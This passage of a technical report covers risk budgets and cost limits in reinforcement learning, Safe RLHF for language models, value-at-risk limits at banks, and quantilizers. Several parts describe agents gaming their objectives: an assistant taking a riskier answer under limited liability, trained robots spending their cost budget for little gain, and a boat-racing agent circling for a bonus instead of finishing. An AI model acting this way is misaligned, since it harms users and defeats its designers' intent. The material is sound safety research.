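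Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, checks each action of a trained agent against the remaining budget. The method divides the budget by the number of steps left and replaces any action that would use more than this share. In dense or quickly changing traffic, it reduces the share further. Across four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 0.082 to 0.007. The guarantee assumes that the agent always has a fallback action that uses little enough of the budget, and Tomashevskiy cautions that measuring collisions in a simulator cannot replace tests on real vehicles.

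Any unused share of the budget carries over to later steps. In steady traffic, an agent with a budget of 10 for ten steps may use about 1 at the first step. If it uses nothing for nine steps, it may use nearly all 10 at the last, so the rule is most permissive at the end of a careful run.

### When running out of budget ends the run

Some designers enforce a budget by stopping the agent when the budget runs out. McMahan and Zhu point out that this gives the agent an incentive to take unsafe actions if it keeps the reward it has earned up to that moment. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the prospect of being stopped changes an agent's attitude to risk. The agent in the paper repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain payoffs. Gains add to its budget, losses reduce it, and the run ends if the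 budget reaches zero.

An agent that goes bankrupt loses all future rewards, which makes it cautious. But it can never lose more than its current budget b, so any larger loss counts only as b. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this *limited liability*, and it makes large risks more attractive. They prove that an agent with a large enough budget maximizes its expected reward. With a small budget, it tends to put survival first when many steps remain and to take risks when few remain.

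One example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 90% and subtracts 20 otherwise. A very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 95% but subtracts 100 otherwise. The moderate answer is better on average, adding 7 compared with 4.5. But if the budget is 10 and only one answer remains, the assistant can lose only 10 if either answer fails. The moderate answer is then worth 8 and the detailed one 9, so the assistant chooses the detailed answer even though it could do the user far more harm.

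Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a gambling game on five language models. A player with $1 chooses in each round between a certain gain of $1 and a coin toss that wins or loses $10. With three rounds left, the toss is the better first move if bankruptcy cancels the debt, with an expected final wealth of $6.88 compared with $6.50. With ten rounds left, the certain gain is better, and all five models took it. With three rounds left, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the toss when told to think for as long as they needed, but the certain gain when told to answer quickly. The other two chose the certain gain. This was an informal test of 2025 models, and the models weren't told whether the player would still owe money after going bankrupt.

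A larger penalty does not help, because an agent with a budget of 10 treats a loss of 1,000 the same as a loss of 100. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer can instead raise the reward for an alternative that cannot produce the harmful outcome, if one exists. In the assistant's case, that alternative could be asking the user for more detail. The designer can also make the agent plan further ahead, so that it loses more future reward if it is stopped.

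## Simulated robots trained under a cost limit

The theorems in the earlier sections describe optimal policies, but many AI agents learn their policies through *reinforcement learning*, a process of trial and error that rarely finds an optimal one. Trained agents still often incur costs close to the limit. The usual training method steers them towards it, whether or not the extra cost brings much reward.

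### A limit of 25 per episode

Much of the evidence comes from simulated robots. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2023) presents a collection of tasks in which a robot earns reward for driving to a series of goals, pressing buttons or pushing a box. It incurs costs when it enters a hazardous area, touches a fragile vase or hits a moving object. In a second group of tasks, a robot earns more reward by running faster but incurs costs if it runs too fast. The standard limit is an average cost of 25 per episode, or run.

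The collection extends OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). By default, each step with an unsafe contact in Safety Gym has a cost of 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A cost limit of 25 therefore allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps on average. Goals and hazards change position at random between episodes, so the robot cannot memorize a route.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and argued for limits instead of fixed penalties, for much the same reasons as Geibel and Wysotzki. They add that a safety requirement generally has a point beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for scraped vases but much less so for the probability of a catastrophe, where going from 1% to 0.5% is worth as much as going from 1.5% to 1%.

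### A price that moves during training

Most of these robots learn by *Lagrangian training*, which adjusts the multiplier λ while the policy is still improving. In each round, the agent runs some episodes and changes its policy slightly to increase reward minus λ times cost. The algorithm then compares the average cost with the limit d:

new λ = max(0, old λ + K × (average cost − d)).

The constant K sets how fast λ changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned penalty for violations and notes that the method needs only small changes to the code of standard algorithms.

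This rule explains why trained agents can saturate a limit without being optimal. If the average cost is below d, λ falls until the cost rises to d or λ reaches zero. A positive λ therefore stays constant only when the cost equals the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) accordingly treats the limit as a setpoint, like the temperature set on a thermostat.

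Across 18 tasks in the 2019 tests by Ray and colleagues, two Lagrangian methods removed about 98% of the excess cost of an agent trained without a limit, but earned only 24% and 33% of its reward. A third method, which recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update, earned 78% of the reward but left 59% of the excess cost.

### Why training swings between two policies

The single decision from earlier in the report shows why λ has to keep changing. The risky action earns 10 instead of 1 and has a 4% chance of catastrophe, the budget is 1%, and the two actions tie when λ is 225. Suppose the agent finds the best policy for the current λ in every round. When λ is below 225, the agent always takes the risk and exceeds the budget by 3 percentage points, and when λ is above 225, it never takes the risk and stays 1 point under. One risky round raises λ as much as three safe rounds lower it,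 so the agent takes the risk in a quarter of all rounds. That is the optimal frequency, but each round's policy takes the risk either always or never, so the agent doesn't have the optimal policy whenever training stops.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a place between them. The robot can do this by tossing a fair coin at every move. Under a deterministic policy, it always leaves the middle in the same direction and so neglects one of the regions. No fixed weighting of the three goals guarantees that a robot will learn to visit both regions.

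Their remedy is to continue the λ updates after training. The agent learns a good policy for every value of λ and then switches between these policies as λ moves. Over a long run, the average costs meet their limits with probability one, and the reward comes as close to the optimum as the designer wants if λ moves slowly enough. Like the steering policies for the long-running machine, this method works only for a system that keeps running. *ReLOAD* (2023) changes the training updates instead, so that the final policy converges to an optimal one. It performed better than training with λ fixed at its optimal value.

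A neural network changes in small steps, so in practice its policy swings instead of jumping. Let q again be the probability of taking the risky action. If the agent adjusts q gradually, the single decision gives

rate of change of q = 9 − 0.04λ,

rate of change of λ = α × (0.04q − 0.01),

where α plays the role of K. These are the equations of a pendulum without friction. When q is above 0.25, λ rises, and once λ passes 225, q starts to fall. But λ is at its highest just as q returns to 0.25, so q continues down past it. Ignoring the bounds on q and λ, the swings never die out.

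Stooke and colleagues saw the same quarter-cycle lag between cost and λ in simulated robots. In most Safety Gym tasks, the cost oscillated or overshot and settled slowly. In their general equations, the damping comes from curvature in the reward and the cost. A coin toss has no damping because its reward and cost are both linear in q.

They damp the swings by adding two terms to λ, both borrowed from industrial controllers. One is proportional to the current excess over the limit, so λ begins to fall as soon as the cost does. In the pendulum equations, this term makes the swings shrink until q settles at 0.25. A changing λ can thus reach the mixture that no fixed λ can single out. The other term raises λ when the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still below the limit. In a button-pressing task with a four-legged robot, the proportional term removed most of the swings without reducing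 the reward much. Simply making λ change faster also removed them, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot learned less.

Ji and colleagues confirm that these extra terms reduce the time a robot spends far above the limit during training. However, the controlled version's final policy exceeded the limit on 11 of 20 navigation tasks, compared with 6 for the ordinary Lagrangian version of the same algorithm. The ordinary version ended below half the limit on another 8 tasks and came within 10% of it on only 2. These figures come from few evaluation episodes, so some of the variation is probably noise.

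### Limiting the average or the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured more carefully how trained robots use a cost budget. They compared agents with a limit on average cost to agents with a limit on average *excess*, the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the budget. An episode that stays within the budget has an excess of zero, so a low-cost episode cannot offset a high-cost one. Taken literally, a limit of zero on the average excess forbids every overrun.

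Like the budget-tracking agents in the previous section, most of these agents observe their total cost so far. A second neural network estimates the whole range of costs that might still follow, whereas most methods estimate only the average. Some agents also trained with a budget drawn at random between 0 and 30 for each episode, with a separate λ for each budget. They can then work under any budget in that range without further training.

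The table shows the results for CarGoal1, in which a small car drives to one goal after another while avoiding hazardous areas. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained each kind of agent five times from different random starting points and tested each policy in 1,000 episodes with a budget of 25. The return is the total reward in an episode.

| Limit applies to | Budget in training | Agent sees its cost so far | Mean return | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
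|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Varied | Yes | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess | Varied | Yes | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Average cost | Always 25 | Yes | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Excess | Always 25 | Yes | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average cost | Always 25 | No | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

The agent in the top row looks much like the optimal policies of the theorems. Its mean cost is just under the limit, but more than a third of its episodes exceed the limit, by 21 on average. The remaining episodes cost only about 12 on average, which keeps the overall mean under the limit. Random changes in the layout between episodes can produce this mix without a randomized policy, as the sensor reading did for the cave rover.

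Limiting the excess instead cut the share of episodes over 25 from 36.4% to 9.4% and the average excess per episode from about 7.6 to 0.6. The return fell by only 2%, from 34.0 to 33.3. The agent did not fully meet the limit on excess, which even one overrun breaks, but its average cost was less than half of what the limit on average cost allowed.

That 2% probably understates how much avoiding overruns reduces the return. The best agent with a limit on average cost earned 36.8, about 10% more than the agent that earned 33.3. Of the two agents that tracked their costs and always trained with a budget of 25, the one with a limit on excess earned 18% less. Training with varied budgets helped the agent with a limit on excess and hurt the one with a limit on average cost, so the comparison between the top two rows favors the limit on excess.

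### Spending more without earning more

Among the three agents with a limit on average cost, the one with the highest cost earned the lowest reward. It can't have been optimal, because another policy earned 36.8 at a cost of 21.1. The other two agents seem to have stayed below the limit of 25, but their mean costs varied between training runs. Their 95% intervals, 21.1 ± 6.5 and 19.2 ± 5.8, both reach 25, so the gap may be due to chance variation across only five runs.

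Other tasks show more clearly that reaching the cost limit is weak evidence of a policy's quality. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained robots with the Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Its mean cost came within 10% of the limit on 9 of 16 navigation tasks. On one of these, in which a car pushes a box, its cost was 24.5 and its reward was 0.4. Their own agent that had a limit on average cost and did not observe its past costs had a cost of 25.3 on the same task and a reward of 13.9. Both agents saturated the limit, as the λ rule would lead one to expect, but the PPO agent had hardly learned the task.

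Trained agents can also exceed the limit by a wide margin. The agent trained with varied budgets and a limit on average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on 12 of the 16 navigation tasks. On CarCircle2, where a car earns reward for circling close to a boundary, its mean cost was 83.9. One possible safeguard is to set a stricter limit than necessary. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires lowered the budget from 25 to 5 for Sauté, an older method that penalizes an agent heavily once its budget runs out, costs fell on all 22 tasks, but the average cost stayed above 5 on every navigation task, and returns were mostly the same or lower.

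The value of extra budget depends heavily on the task. On CarGoal1, the agent with a limit on excess and varied budgets earned returns of 26.2, 30.1, 32.2 and 33.3 with budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25. Its mean costs were 1.5, 2.2, 6.4 and 11.0, respectively. Raising the budget from 0 to 5 increased the mean cost by 0.7 and the return by 3.9, while raising it from 15 to 25 increased the mean cost by 4.6 and the return by only 1.1. Optimal policies also have diminishing gains, as the concave curve for the long-running machine showed.

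In most of the tasks that limit speed, a larger cost budget barely increased return. Raising the budget from 0 to 25 increased the same agent's return by 0.9% for one running robot, 1.7% for a humanoid and 8% for a swimmer. For the other three robots, average return fell, but by no more than the variation between training runs. Yet with a budget of 25, four of the six robots had mean costs between 24 and 26. Moghimi and Ávila Pires observed that the trained robots tended to run too fast at the start of an episode, use up the budget and then slow down. They suspect that this change of pace makes the robots less stable.

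The saturation theorem applies only when a larger budget would raise the reward, so it does not explain why the robot uses so much of the budget here. A simpler explanation is that the constraint penalizes only cost above 25, so the robot has no reason to stay well below that limit, even if using the budget achieves almost nothing. If the cost were a probability of catastrophe, a designer would have accepted real danger for little or no benefit, and the agent's high use of the budget would wrongly suggest that the risk had brought a useful gain.

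When a task has several limits, one budget can also go unused because another limit restricts the robot. On a harder version of the driving task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires limited the excess separately for entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases. With all three budgets at zero, the car's return was −0.33. Raising only the hazard budget to 25 increased the return to 2.36, and the car used 5.89 of that budget. Raising only the budget for moving vases gave a return of 6.58. Raising both gave 13.30, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined, presumably because a short route often crosses hazards and also pushes vases aside.

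### Language models with a limit on harm

Developers have also applied Lagrangian training to language models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. Safe RLHF uses people's judgments to train one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. The language model then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit, and λ is adjusted during training. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of limit to fine-tune Pythia-70m, a very small language model.

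Ideally, every possible response would stay below the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, so Safe RLHF and many later methods limit the average harm score instead. The average is a weak guarantee because scores can be negative as well as positive. For example, nine responses that score −1 and one that scores 9 average zero. A model could therefore meet the limit by lowering the scores of answers that are already harmless.

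Language models do differ from the single decision in one useful way. The training objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows in its statement of Safe RLHF. The penalty is β times the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It breaks the tie between policies. Suppose that the agent in the single decision starts from a fair coin toss and β is 1. For any λ, its best probability q of taking the risky action then satisfies

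ln(q / (1 − q)) = 9 − 0.04λ.

The best q now changes smoothly with λ, and q = 0.25 is the only optimum when λ is about 252. With such a penalty, a fixed λ can select the right mixture if the designer knows which λ to use. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the moving λ with a fixed penalty.

Other successors change the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a 2025 method, HC-RLHF, that replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that must hold with high confidence. A 2026 method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, so a good average no longer offsets a few very harmful responses.

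## Investors and banks under a limit on the probability of loss

Investment firms often limit the probability of a large loss rather than the average loss. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, work out how an investor behaves under such a limit. The best plan accepts large losses in the worst market conditions, up to the full allowed probability, and those losses are larger than they would be without the limit.

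*Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with probability α over a given period. A cap on VaR is therefore a chance constraint, since it requires the probability of ending below some floor of wealth to be at most α.

### Which losses to insure

Suppose an investor starts with W₀, and final wealth W depends on the state of the market at the end of the year. In Basak and Shapiro's model, trading in stocks and a bond lets the investor arrange any affordable pattern of final wealth. It is as if a shop sold, for each state, a claim that pays $1 in that state and nothing otherwise. Let ξ be the price of the claim divided by the probability of its state. The worst states have the highest ξ, because money is scarce there. The investor's problem is:

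maximize E[u(W)], subject to E[ξW] ≤ W₀ and P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α.

Here F is the floor, and u is the investor's utility, which rises with wealth but ever more slowly.

Multipliers simplify this problem as they did for the long-running machine. Money gets a price y, and reaching the floor earns a bonus m. The investor can then choose W separately in each state to maximize

u(W) − yξW + m × (1 if W ≥ F, otherwise 0).

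Without the bonus, the best choice is the wealth W* at which u′(W*) = yξ, and it falls as ξ rises. In good states W* is above the floor anyway. In the others, the investor can accept W* or pay to raise wealth to exactly F. Leaving the bonus aside, raising it loses

D(ξ) = [u(W*) − yξW*] − [u(F) − yξF].

This loss is zero where W* equals F and grows at the rate y(F − W*) as ξ rises, so insurance is less worthwhile in more expensive states. The investor insures as long as D is below m and accepts W* in all states with higher ξ.

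The optimal plan therefore sets wealth to W* in good states, F in middling ones, and W* again in the worst, where W* is far below F. If the limit binds, m takes the value at which the abandoned states have a total probability of exactly α. No other plan has a higher score in any state, so by the argument behind Beutler and Ross's key inequality, no permitted plan has a higher expected utility. Basak and Shapiro point out that the abandoned states are always the most expensive ones, whatever the investor's tastes or wealth.

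### One state in a hundred

An investor has $100, a floor of $90 and an α of 1%, and faces 100 equally likely states. A claim that pays $1 in a single state costs 0.9 cents for each of 80 good states, 1.25 cents for each of 18 weak ones, 2 cents for the second-worst state and 3.5 cents for the worst. The investor has logarithmic utility, which values equal percentage gains equally. The table shows final wealth under various limits.

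| Limit | Good states | Weak states | Second-worst state | Worst state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $111.11 | $80.00 | $50.00 | $28.57 |
| At most a 1% chance of ending below $90 | $106.93 | $90.00 | $90.00 | $27.50 |
| Losses below $90 worth at most $2.19 today | $106.93 | $90.00 | $69.06 | $39.46 |
| Never below $90 | $103.89 | $90.00 | $90.00 | $90.00 |

With no limit, a logarithmic investor spends $1 on each state and ends below $90 in 20 of them. The 1% limit allows only one such state. Securing $90 costs $3.15 in the worst state but only $1.80 in the second-worst, so the investor secures the second-worst and lets wealth fall below $90 in the worst. Securing the worst state and abandoning the second-worst would leave $47.28 in the abandoned state, but only $105.08 in each good state. To this investor, abandoning the worst state instead of the second-worst is worth the same as having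 0.86% more wealth in every state.

The investor ends up with less in the worst state because some of the money for it goes to insuring the other 19 bad states. Bringing those 19 up to $90 costs $22.05, which is $3.05 more than the investor would otherwise spend on them. To cover the difference, the investor spends about 96 cents instead of $1 on each of the 80 good states and on the worst state.

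The limit still does much of what a regulator would want, cutting the average shortfall below $90 from $2.81 to $0.63. Basak and Shapiro's finding concerns only the worst states, where the limit makes losses a modest 1% to 10% larger in the cases they tabulate.

The drop at the edge of the abandoned region is much larger. In one of Basak and Shapiro's numerical cases, the investor again has logarithmic utility, an α of 1% and a floor at 90% of starting wealth, over one year. Without the limit, the investor would end below the floor 28% of the time. With it, wealth is at the floor in 37% of cases, and in the worst 1% it drops straight from 90% to 40% of the starting amount or less. They show that an investor near that edge late in the year holds more in stocks than someone with no limit would, in the hope of climbing back to the floor.

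Once wealth is below the floor, a further loss uses up no more of the allowed probability. Only the investor's own dislike of losses keeps wealth in the worst state at $27.50 rather than near zero. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong, 2017) considers investors without that restraint, who seek risk when facing losses. In many standard market models, neither a VaR limit nor a limit on *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases, reduces the utility these investors can achieve. A limit based on a second utility function that penalizes large losses more heavily can restrain them.

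The same applies to a limit on the probability of catastrophe when catastrophes differ in size. Suppose a plant is allowed a 1% chance of an accident, and can risk either one that would injure ten people or one that would injure ten thousand. The limit is the same for both, so if the reward doesn't depend on injuries either, the best policy takes whichever risk yields more reward.

### Limiting the size of the loss

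Basak and Shapiro's alternative is a cap on the present value of expected losses below the floor:

E[ξ × max(F − W, 0)] ≤ ε.

This limit resembles the one on excess cost that Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave their robots. Each extra dollar in a state below the floor reduces the loss counted against the cap, which acts like a discount on claims that pay in the worst states. The plan again has three regions, but the investor buys partial insurance in the last one. Wealth there is higher than without a limit and no longer jumps at the region's edge. The share held in stocks never exceeds that of an investor without a limit.

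The third row of the table sets the cap at $2.19, the present value of the loss under the 1% limit. Good states are as profitable as before. The loss is spread over two states, and the worst one leaves $39.46 instead of $27.50. The investor prefers this plan, but it breaks the limit on probability because it has a 2% chance of ending below $90.

Basak and Shapiro report that losses in the worst states are often two to ten times as large under a VaR limit as under the limit they propose. The largest ratios come from comparing a loose VaR limit with a tight cap on losses. When both limits allow roughly the same expected loss overall, the ratio is between 1.3 and 2 for an investor with logarithmic utility and a three-month horizon.

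Basak and Shapiro's VaR limit applies only at the end of the period. *Optimal consumption and investment with bounded downside risk for power utility functions* (2010) instead limits VaR or expected shortfall throughout the period. Basak and Shapiro say that repeating the VaR limit over time preserves the structure of their solution, so more frequent checks alone do not remove the problem.

### Why the investor needs no coin

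With 100 equally likely states and an α of 1.5%, the investor would want to toss a coin between abandoning one state and abandoning two. Prices vary continuously in Basak and Shapiro's model, so the investor can move the edge of the abandoned region until the region's probability is exactly 1.5%, without tossing a coin.

Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove a general theorem of this kind for *atomless* models, in which no single state ever has positive probability, either at the start or after any action. In an atomless discounted CMDP with bounded rewards and costs, every policy, even one that randomizes and depends on the past, has a deterministic counterpart with exactly the same expected reward and costs. The theorem also covers undiscounted atomless problems in which runs end soon enough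 under every policy.

In the single decision from earlier in the report, the risky action earns 10 instead of 1, and the budget is a 1% chance of catastrophe. Suppose the agent first observes a number x, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the risky action causes a catastrophe with probability 8% × x, which averages 4%, as before. Ignoring x and tossing two coins to take the risk with probability 1/4 still earns 3.25 on average at a 1% risk. The deterministic rule "take the risk if x is between 0.375 and 0.625" achieves the same, because those values make up a quarter of the range and average one half.

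A theorem by Lyapunov guarantees that such a set exists for a single step. Choosing the risky action on some set of states adds some reward and some risk. If no single state has positive probability, the pairs of reward and risk that different sets can produce form a convex region, so any pair between two achievable pairs can also be achieved without randomizing. Dvoretzky and colleagues used this theorem to prove the one-step result for finitely many actions.

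Over many steps, an action also changes which states the agent visits later, so the amounts no longer simply add up. Feinberg and Piunovskiy show that any deterministic policy can be changed continuously into any other, so the achievable values of a single total form an interval. They extend the result to several totals by induction.

By the theorem, a deterministic policy can match the coin, but the agent can do better by using x sensibly. If it takes the risk whenever x is below 0.5, its overall chance of catastrophe is still 1% and it earns 5.5. Like the investor, it uses its risk budget where the reward per unit of risk is highest. It also accepts risks above 1% even after observing x, such as a risk of 3.9% at x = 0.49.

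### How often banks exceed their own figures

Regulators require large banks to estimate a daily VaR with α at 1%. A *breach* is a day on which the trading loss exceeds the VaR, so an accurate VaR produces one breach in 100 days on average. Breach counts are only indirect evidence about how banks use a risk limit. VaR rises with a bank's risk, so a bank with accurate figures has breaches on 1% of days whether it trades boldly or cautiously. Too few breaches mean that the bank overstates its VaR. If it also keeps the overstated figure under a cap, it takes less risk than the cap permits.

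Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined daily results from six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Accurate VaR figures would have produced about 36 breaches over 3,640 bank-days, but there were 16. Fourteen of those came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. The other two came in the remaining 3,255 bank-days. The breaches were also large, exceeding the VaR at one bank by an average of 5.8 standard deviations of its daily results.

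Canadian banks had even fewer breaches. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found two breaches in 7,354 trading days at the six largest banks. There would have been 74 if the banks' Value-at-Risk figures had been accurate.

The financial crisis reversed the pattern. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large US banks from the early 2000s. Before June 2007, most had almost no breaches, and their VaRs averaged about twice the loss actually exceeded on 1% of days. During the crisis, breaches occurred on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% at the other two. Over the whole period, four of the five had breach rates statistically indistinguishable from 1%. An overseer who checked only the long-run average would have found little wrong, even though nearly all the breaches were clustered.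 In an extreme case reported in FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*, UBS had 16 breaches in one quarter after none since 1998.

The banks estimated VaR from one to five years of past prices, so data from calm years kept the estimates low for months after markets turned. Basak and Shapiro also predict that investors with VaR limits make falling markets more volatile, but O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that VaRs that adjust so slowly could have had such a strong effect.

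In the first quarter of 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, nine systemically important US banks had 57 breaches, about ten times the expected number. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) attributes these mainly to the markets, because even the best simple models tested on a basic portfolio had six breaches, close to the banks' average of 6.3. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports at most seven breaches a quarter across about three dozen US banks from mid-2020 to September 2021, then 10 to 30 a quarter until early 2023. With accurate figures, the banks would have had about 23 a quarter.

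### Why banks overstate their risk, and when they understate it

A bank must hold capital in proportion to its VaR, and too many breaches raise the multiplier. In the US schedule given by Abboud and colleagues, the multiplier is 3 for four or fewer breaches in 250 trading days, 3.4 for five, and 4 for ten or more. There is no penalty for too few breaches. Even a bank with perfectly accurate figures would have five or more breaches about 11% of the time, so it has a reason to leave a margin. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, names these one-sided penalties as a cause of banks overstating their VaR.

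Regulatory penalties can't explain all of the overstatement of VaR. Four of the six banks in Berkowitz and O'Brien's study reported VaRs between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days. Overstating VaR by 60% raises the capital requirement by 60%, whereas the harshest multiplier raises it by only a third. A bank might still accept the higher requirement to avoid closer supervision, but much of the overstatement may not have been deliberate.

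Berkowitz and O'Brien describe two more mundane causes. The banks' reported profits included fees, which their VaRs left out. Subtracting each bank's average profit from its daily results brings the average breach rate close to 1%, but hardly changes the rates of the three banks with the most overstated VaRs. Several of the most conservative banks also added up separate VaRs for different kinds of trades, as if the worst losses on all of them would fall on the same day. The three banks that overstated most had less experience with such models.

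Banks can also have an incentive to understate their risk, because a lower VaR reduces the capital they must hold today, while any penalty comes later. *Strategic under reporting of bank risk* finds that when a bank's equity capital falls, it has substantially more breaches in the following quarter. The effect is strongest at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system is under stress. Together with the earlier evidence, this suggests that banks overstate their risk when capital is plentiful and understate it when capital is scarce. If so, the risk that banks leave unused in calm years is poor evidence that they would stay below a limit under pressure.

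Regulators may also suspend the penalties in a crisis. In 2020, US regulators disregarded all breaches between March 6 and 27, which spared the banks $3.3 billion in extra capital requirements. Forcing banks to raise capital in a falling market can deepen the fall, but a bank that expects such relief has less reason to keep a margin. But the relief isn't automatic. After the tariff announcements of April 2025 caused another wave of breaches, the Federal Reserve made JP Morgan hold billions of dollars more in capital, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*.

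## Quantilizers: when randomizing is itself the protection

The designer of an AI system may not know which of the system's actions would be catastrophic, and so can't write down a cost function for a CMDP. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* for this situation in a 2016 workshop paper. It ranks actions by expected reward and draws one at random from the top fraction q of a *base distribution* that the designer trusts. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it.

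One of MIRI's examples is a system tasked with making money on the stock market. If its reward doesn't account for market crashes, the plan with the highest reward may cause one. Accepting any plan that is good enough doesn't solve the problem. Taylor et al. (2016) point out that if a system is meant to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the goal.

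### One limit for every possible cost

Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution, x(a) for the probability that the agent takes it, and r(a) for its expected reward. The designer doesn't know the cost c(a), but can require that, whatever it is, the agent's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution:

maximize Σ r(a) x(a), subject to Σ c(a) x(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ c(a) D(a) for every cost function c ≥ 0.

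There are infinitely many such cost functions, but the limits reduce to one cap per action:

x(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a.

The cap on an action follows from applying the limit to the cost function that is 1 for that action and 0 for all others, whose expected cost is x(a) for the agent and D(a) for the base distribution. Conversely, if every cap holds, then for any nonnegative cost function c, multiplying each cap by c(a) and summing over actions gives the original limit.

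If a policy leaves room under one action's cap but gives some probability to an action with a lower reward, shifting a little probability to the better action raises the reward and breaks no cap. The optimal policy is therefore the quantilizer, which fills the cap of the best action, then that of the second-best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The actions it uses have a total base probability of q, or slightly more if the last cap is only partly full.

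Every cap it touches is binding, except perhaps the last one. It must also randomize unless some action has a base probability of at least q, because otherwise no cap reaches 1. (With known costs, each limit adds at most one action to the draw, but here there are as many limits as actions.)

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no policy has a better worst-case guarantee than a quantilizer. A policy that ever takes an action with a base probability of zero has no guarantee, because the hidden cost of that action could be arbitrarily large.

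### One hidden catastrophe among 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions, all equally likely under the base distribution. The worst earns a reward of 0.1, the next 0.2, and so on up to 100. One of them would cause a catastrophe, but nobody knows which. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer takes each of the best 100 actions with probability 1%. The probability of the catastrophic action therefore rises from 0.1% to 1% if it is among those 100, and falls to zero otherwise. An agent that maximizes reward always takes the top action, so if that is the catastrophic one, the catastrophe is certain.

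The last column of the table gives the average result if the catastrophic action is in the draw and subtracts 1,000 from the reward.

| q | Actions in the draw | Average reward | Highest possible chance of catastrophe | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50.05 | 0.1% | 49.05 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 75.05 | 0.2% | 73.05 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95.05 | 1% | 85.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.55 | 10% | −0.45 |
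| 0.001 | 1 | 100 | 100% | −900 |

A designer with a budget of 1% would choose q = 0.1. More generally, if the base distribution causes a catastrophe with probability at most ε and the budget is d, setting q to ε/d keeps the agent within the budget.

### What the draw protects against

In the single decision with a known 4% risk, the agent randomized only to use up its budget, which raised the risk from zero to 1%. For the quantilizer, choosing an action deterministically instead of drawing one at random raises the worst-case risk from 1% to 100%. If the designer found out which action was catastrophic, the agent could exclude it and always take the best of the others.

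An operator who sees which action a quantilizer has drawn also has no reason to think it more dangerous than the other 99. In the single decision, by contrast, the agent knew after tossing two heads that it faced a 4% risk.

This protection matters only if high rewards and hidden dangers tend to go together. If the catastrophic action were equally likely to have any rank, the top action would be catastrophic with probability 0.1%, and the maximizer would be as safe as the base distribution. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* using Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on random lists but slow on certain others. Shuffling a list before sorting it doesn't help if its order is already random, but it protects against the worst order. They argue that agents run into the worst case because an error that inflates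 an action's reward also gives the agent a reason to choose it. In one case Carey describes, a program trained to play a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect a bonus instead of finishing the race.

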